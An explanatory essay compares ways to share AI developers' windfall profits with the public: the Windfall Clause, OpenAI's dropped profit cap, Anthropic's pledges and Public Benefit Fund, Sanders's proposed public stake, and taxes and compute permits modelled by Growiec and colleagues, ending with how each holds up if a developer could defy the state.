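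Signing early also helps legally. American courts give managers wide freedom to make donations, and they judge a decision by what the managers knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been valued at $100 million. He made more than $5.3 billion from them in 2012 and 2013, but this did not make the grant excessive. A board that signed the Clause when it already expected a windfall would have a weaker defence.

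The Clause would not affect the fortunes AI has created so far. With world output at about $100 trillion, a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $100 billion, and it would owe only $9 billion on a profit of $1 trillion.

### Avoiding payment and choosing recipients

A company could cut its payment by splitting into smaller ones. One company earning 9% of world output would owe about 1.6% of world output. Ten companies earning 0.9% each would together owe 0.08%, a twentieth as much. The Clause would therefore have to treat companies with the same owners as a single company.

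A company could also reduce what it owes by moving its profits. If the company in the 2060 example paid a sister company an extra $2,320 billion for computing, what it owes under the Clause would fall from $488 billion to $24 billion. Or it could spend its income on training ever larger models and report no profit. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting and monitoring could prevent some of this, but they accept that the Clause alone probably can't stop a company that deliberately breaks its contract. The contract would also have to name a fund or charity with the right to sue.

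They leave open who would receive the money. They want the distributor to be effective, accountable and seen by the public as legitimate, but also acceptable to developers, who might otherwise refuse to sign. If developers influence the choice, they may favour recipients who support them.

A common objection is that elected governments should tax windfalls and decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxation might be better overall, but reply that the Clause needs the consent of individual companies rather than a political majority, and that it could pay people in every country, which national taxes rarely do. No leading developer is known to have signed the Clause.

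### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI's founding non-profit set up a company to raise money and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. An investor who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit.

In May 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would drop the cap. He said it had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after negotiating conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The non-profit received about 26% of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

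By replacing the profit cap with a 26% stake, OpenAI gave its non-profit more in ordinary outcomes but less in the extreme ones the cap was meant for. As a simplified example, suppose investors had put in $1 billion under a 100-fold cap, so the first $100 billion would go to them, and nobody else had a claim on the company. If the company became worth $80 billion, the non-profit would get nothing under the cap but $20.8 billion from the stake. If it became worth $10 trillion, the non-profit would get $9.9 trillion under the cap but only $2.6 trillion from the stake. The two arrangements would give the non-profit the same amount at a value of about $135 billion.

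OpenAI made this change as very large profits were becoming more plausible, which is when you would expect a company to want to escape a sharing rule. But Altman's explanation may also be true, since strong competition makes extreme profits less likely. Either way, the people who might have benefited from the non-profit's spending had no vote on the change. The new terms may also change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify them to help it sell shares to the public.

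### Anthropic's pledges and votes

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which would have been worth about $114 billion the day after the company's stock market listing. The company's filing describes the pledges as revocable and doesn't specify when the founders will give or to whom, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The founders may use private foundations or donor-advised funds, which would let them keep influencing where the money goes after giving up the shares.

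Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares without losing control. The company's listing filing, *Form S-1* (2026), describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no right to profits. The founders own it through a joint company, and each can remain a member by keeping 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. Public investors share the other 49.9%, so they cannot outvote the founders when the founders agree. If no majority of the founders agrees, the special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public vote, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

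Shareholders with general votes elect only three of the seven members of Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, chooses the other four. Existing trustees choose new ones (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Amazon and Google own much of the company, but their shares carry no general votes.

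This structure could protect donations from investors who would rather have the money themselves. But it gives outsiders no way to require donations if the founders and trustees change their minds.

In October 2026 Anthropic also put 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might give to charities or pay groups of people directly, such as workers harmed by AI. Anthropic says the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political donations.

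The fund's stake can grow with the company. *Five Percent, If* (Token Runner, 2026) explains that each time the share price rises another 50% and stays there for most of about six months, the board may add up to 2% more. If the price rose a hundredfold and the board approved every addition, the fund would own just under a quarter of the company. Like the Windfall Clause, the plan gives away a larger share after greater success, but the board can decline any addition. Anthropic owns the fund, and Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out until the board approves separate rules. The filing also allows the shares to be sold.

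Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), illustrates the difference with Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. The directors of an ordinary company could hardly refuse such a high offer, even if they thought he was the wrong owner, but the directors of a public benefit corporation would have to consider more than the price. However, being a public benefit corporation doesn't require a company to give away any particular amount of money.

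### Public funds and dividends

A government can impose a tax without the developer's agreement. A profit tax raises little while a developer spends most of its revenue on growth, but a tax paid in shares can capture part of the profits that investors expect later.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed such a tax in 2026. It would require each of the largest AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half its stock to a public fund. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wants the government to share the money and to use its votes and board seats to influence how the companies develop AI. He released the text of the bill on June 18 (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). A seven-member commission would run the fund and pay money directly to the public as the fund's holdings grew. The bill was still a proposal in late August,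 when the Congressional Research Service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge it as unconstitutional (Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*, 2026).

In early talks with the Trump administration, OpenAI proposed a much smaller transfer, in which leading American developers would each put 5% of their shares into a public fund. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). The plan would probably need an act of Congress. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* found no sign that Anthropic, Google or Meta had agreed to take part.

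OpenAI takes the Alaska Permanent Fund as its model, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents an annual dividend. At the end of May, the fund held more than $91.2 billion, or about $123,000 for each resident. OpenAI's 5% would come to about $125 for each American, and a 4% annual payout would give each of them $5 a year.

A public fund that held half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would be worth about $980 billion, with OpenAI valued at $852 billion, as in that estimate, and Anthropic at $1.1 trillion, its value the day after its listing. Paying out 4% a year would give each American about $115. The companies would have to become about 100 times as valuable for that payment to reach $11,500. The fund would therefore be a small benefit now, but it would protect people somewhat if AI companies came to earn a large share of national income.

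One argument for paying the public is that the public helped create AI. *Democratising AI* (2023) points out that generative AI draws value from training data that people produced over centuries. This argument supports paying people in many countries, whereas the American proposals would pay Americans.

A 5% stake would give the government little say in a company's decisions, but half the board seats could let it block them. Sanders sees that power as democratic control. A government could also use it to give its own supporters early access to the best models. A government that relied on AI dividends would have a financial reason to protect the companies' profits, even when more competition would help customers.

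### How the policies perform as AI improves

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare these policies at three levels of automation. In their model, production needs physical capital, K, which includes chips and robots, and thinking work, S, which people or AI can do:

Output = F(K, S)

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)A^ω)^(1/ω)

H is human thinking, A is AI software and β sets their relative importance. When ω is below zero, AI is a tool that still needs people. When ω is zero, AI can do some essential tasks and people must do the rest. When ω is between zero and one, AI can do all the essential work alone.

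If AI remains a tool, its owners' share of income rises at first and then shrinks, because human thinking limits what more software can achieve. Inequality rises and later falls back towards its earlier level. If AI automates some essential tasks, the rise may last longer, but people eventually become the bottleneck again in the remaining tasks.

Once AI can do every essential task, hardware becomes the bottleneck, because developers can copy software onto all the available chips and robots. Hardware owners' share of income then approaches 100%, and inequality stays high unless a policy changes who owns the hardware or who receives the income from it.

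The table gives the paper's main long-run results. *Universal basic capital* means giving everyone part ownership of companies or other capital, and a *token tax* is a tax on the use of AI models. The government pays out the money from each tax or permit sale in equal cash payments.

| Policy | AI is a tool | AI does some essential tasks | AI does all essential tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Ownership and incomes become more equal | Ownership and incomes become more equal | Ownership and incomes become more equal |
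| Tax on capital or computing | Incomes become more equal | Incomes become more equal | Incomes become more equal |
| Permits for computing and robots | Incomes become more equal | Incomes become more equal | Incomes become more equal |
| Land or energy tax | Smaller effect | Smaller effect | Smaller effect |
| Consumption tax | Smaller effect | Smaller effect | Smaller effect, and may fail |
| Token tax | Effect fades | Effect fades | Effect fades |

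In the short run, a token tax may reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because fewer people own AI software than own other capital. The token tax's effect would shrink as software's share of income fell. A 50% tax on software income would raise 20% of all income if software earned 40% of it, but only 0.5% if software earned 1%. A consumption tax may also fail if software's share became that small, because AI could use most of the economy's output to build more hardware, which the tax would not cover.

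Universal basic capital and a capital tax can produce the same incomes. Suppose ten people live in a fully automated economy that earns $100 a year. One person owns enough to receive $91, and the others receive $1 each. A 50% tax, with the revenue shared equally, would leave the owner with $50.50 and everyone else with $5.50. Moving half of every holding into a fund that everyone owns equally would give the same result.

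The two policies differ in what people own. A legislature could end the tax and return the nine to $1 each, but to end the fund it would have to take their property. Payments from the fund would also grow automatically with the capital, whereas Growiec and colleagues expect that under a tax the owners would lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. But people must not be able to sell their permanent stakes in the fund, because richer people could buy them and concentrate ownership again.

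The prediction that software will earn almost nothing depends on market structure. The model assumes that software and hardware each earn roughly what they contribute, and it does not specify how much monopoly power companies have. A developer that controls advanced AI could withhold its software to keep it scarce, then charge chip owners for access. A token tax might then keep raising money for much longer, and a tax on hardware alone could miss much of the developer's profit. The paper does not establish whether software or hardware will be scarcer, so taxing income from both would be safer than taxing only one.

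### Allotments of computing power

If computing power becomes the bottleneck, a government or developer could give it to people directly, as in Altman's idea of a "compute budget". Suppose everyone receives 1,000 hours of chip time a year, which they can use or sell. At $2 an hour, the allotment is worth $2,000. If demand raises the price to $10, it is worth $10,000, and if chips become plentiful and the price falls to 20 cents, it is worth $200. A fixed cash payment of $2,000 would stay the same in both cases.

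Letting people sell each year's hours would help those who need money more than computing. They should not be able to sell their right to all future hours, for the same reason they should not be able to sell their stakes in universal basic capital. People would also need a good model to run on the chips. A developer that kept its best model to itself could leave everyone else far behind, however many hours they had.

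A government could instead sell the right to build computing power and pay out the revenue. Growiec and colleagues discuss *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which countries limit total production of chips and robots, auction permits and pay a "Citizen's Dividend". If the United States sold permits for 10 million chips at $5,000 each, it would raise $50 billion, or about $150 per American. Companies would pay before building anything, so the charge would be harder to avoid than a tax on later profits. But somebody would have to inspect factories and data centres, and countries outside the agreement could build as much as they liked.

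### Investment and relocation

Heavy sharing duties could discourage useful investment. Suppose investors can spend $10 billion on a project with a one-in-ten chance of returning $150 billion. Its average return is $15 billion. A 20% tax on the returns would reduce this to $12 billion, so the project would still be worth funding. A 50% tax would reduce it to $7.5 billion, which is less than the project costs, so the investors would not fund it.

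Sanders's one-time levy would take shares in companies that already exist, so it could not discourage the investment already made in them. But the government would have a commitment problem, because investors in the next company might not believe that the levy would happen only once. If they thought there was an 80% chance of another 50% levy, the average return on the same project would fall to $9 billion, less than it cost.

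A tax can avoid much of this damage if the government also shares the costs. If it paid half of the $10 billion and took half of the returns, investors would spend $5 billion for an average return of $7.5 billion, so the project would still attract them. But the public would lose its $5 billion in nine cases out of ten. The Windfall Clause avoids the problem by taking almost nothing until a company's profits are enormous. People who think AI is advancing too quickly might welcome less investment, though a tax is a poor way to discourage only the dangerous projects.

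Companies could also move to countries with lower taxes. Growiec and colleagues expect tax havens and creative accounting to undermine capital taxes unless governments cooperate. They describe a proposal to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in each country. Suppose a developer earns $100 billion, including $40 billion from American customers, and moves to a country with no profit tax. A tax on profits reported in the United States would collect nothing, but a 20% charge on the $40 billion would still collect $8 billion.

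Land cannot move, and electricity use is easy to measure, so taxes on either are also hard to escape. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources account for less than 5% of income, so these taxes might raise too little until AI made land and energy much more valuable.

American developers have other reasons to stay. Under the chip rule of November 2026, a developer that moved its headquarters abroad would lose its exemption from licences for advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia. It might also lose government contracts. Threats to put new data centres or start-ups abroad are therefore more believable than threats to move a large developer's whole business, at least while that developer depends on American chips.

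### If a developer becomes stronger than the state

All of these rules work only if courts or governments can enforce them, or if the developer wants to keep its word. The table covers the speculative case of a developer that no longer has to obey the state.

| Rule | Who must agree | What it shares | If the developer can defy the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Each developer | Money | Payment becomes voluntary |
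| Founders' pledges | Each founder | Money | Payment stays voluntary |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's board | Money | Payment stays voluntary |
| Profit or capital tax | The legislature | Money | The state can collect only from assets it can still seize |
| Sanders's fund | Congress, and the courts if somebody sues | Money and decisions | The developer can ignore the fund's votes and stop its dividends |
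| OpenAI's 5% plan | Developers and probably Congress | Mainly money | The developer can stop dividends |
| Computing permits | The governments that set the limit | Money, with limits on building | They work only while governments control chip supplies |
| Computing allotments | The legislature or the developer | Access | People keep access only if they hold the chips and a model |

A cash dividend is only as secure as the tax or fund that pays for it. A public fund could protect itself by gradually selling its AI shares and buying other assets, much as Alaska has turned oil revenue into investments outside the oil industry. The fund would then keep some wealth even if a developer stopped paying, but it would miss later growth in AI, and its other assets might be worth little if the developer came to control most of the economy.

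Unlike cash payments, voting rights and building permits give a government power it can use before the developer becomes too strong. The government could vote against moving the best models beyond the reach of its courts, or refuse a permit for a data centre it could not inspect. But it would have to act while the developer still needed its approval, and it might hesitate if a rival country were building faster.
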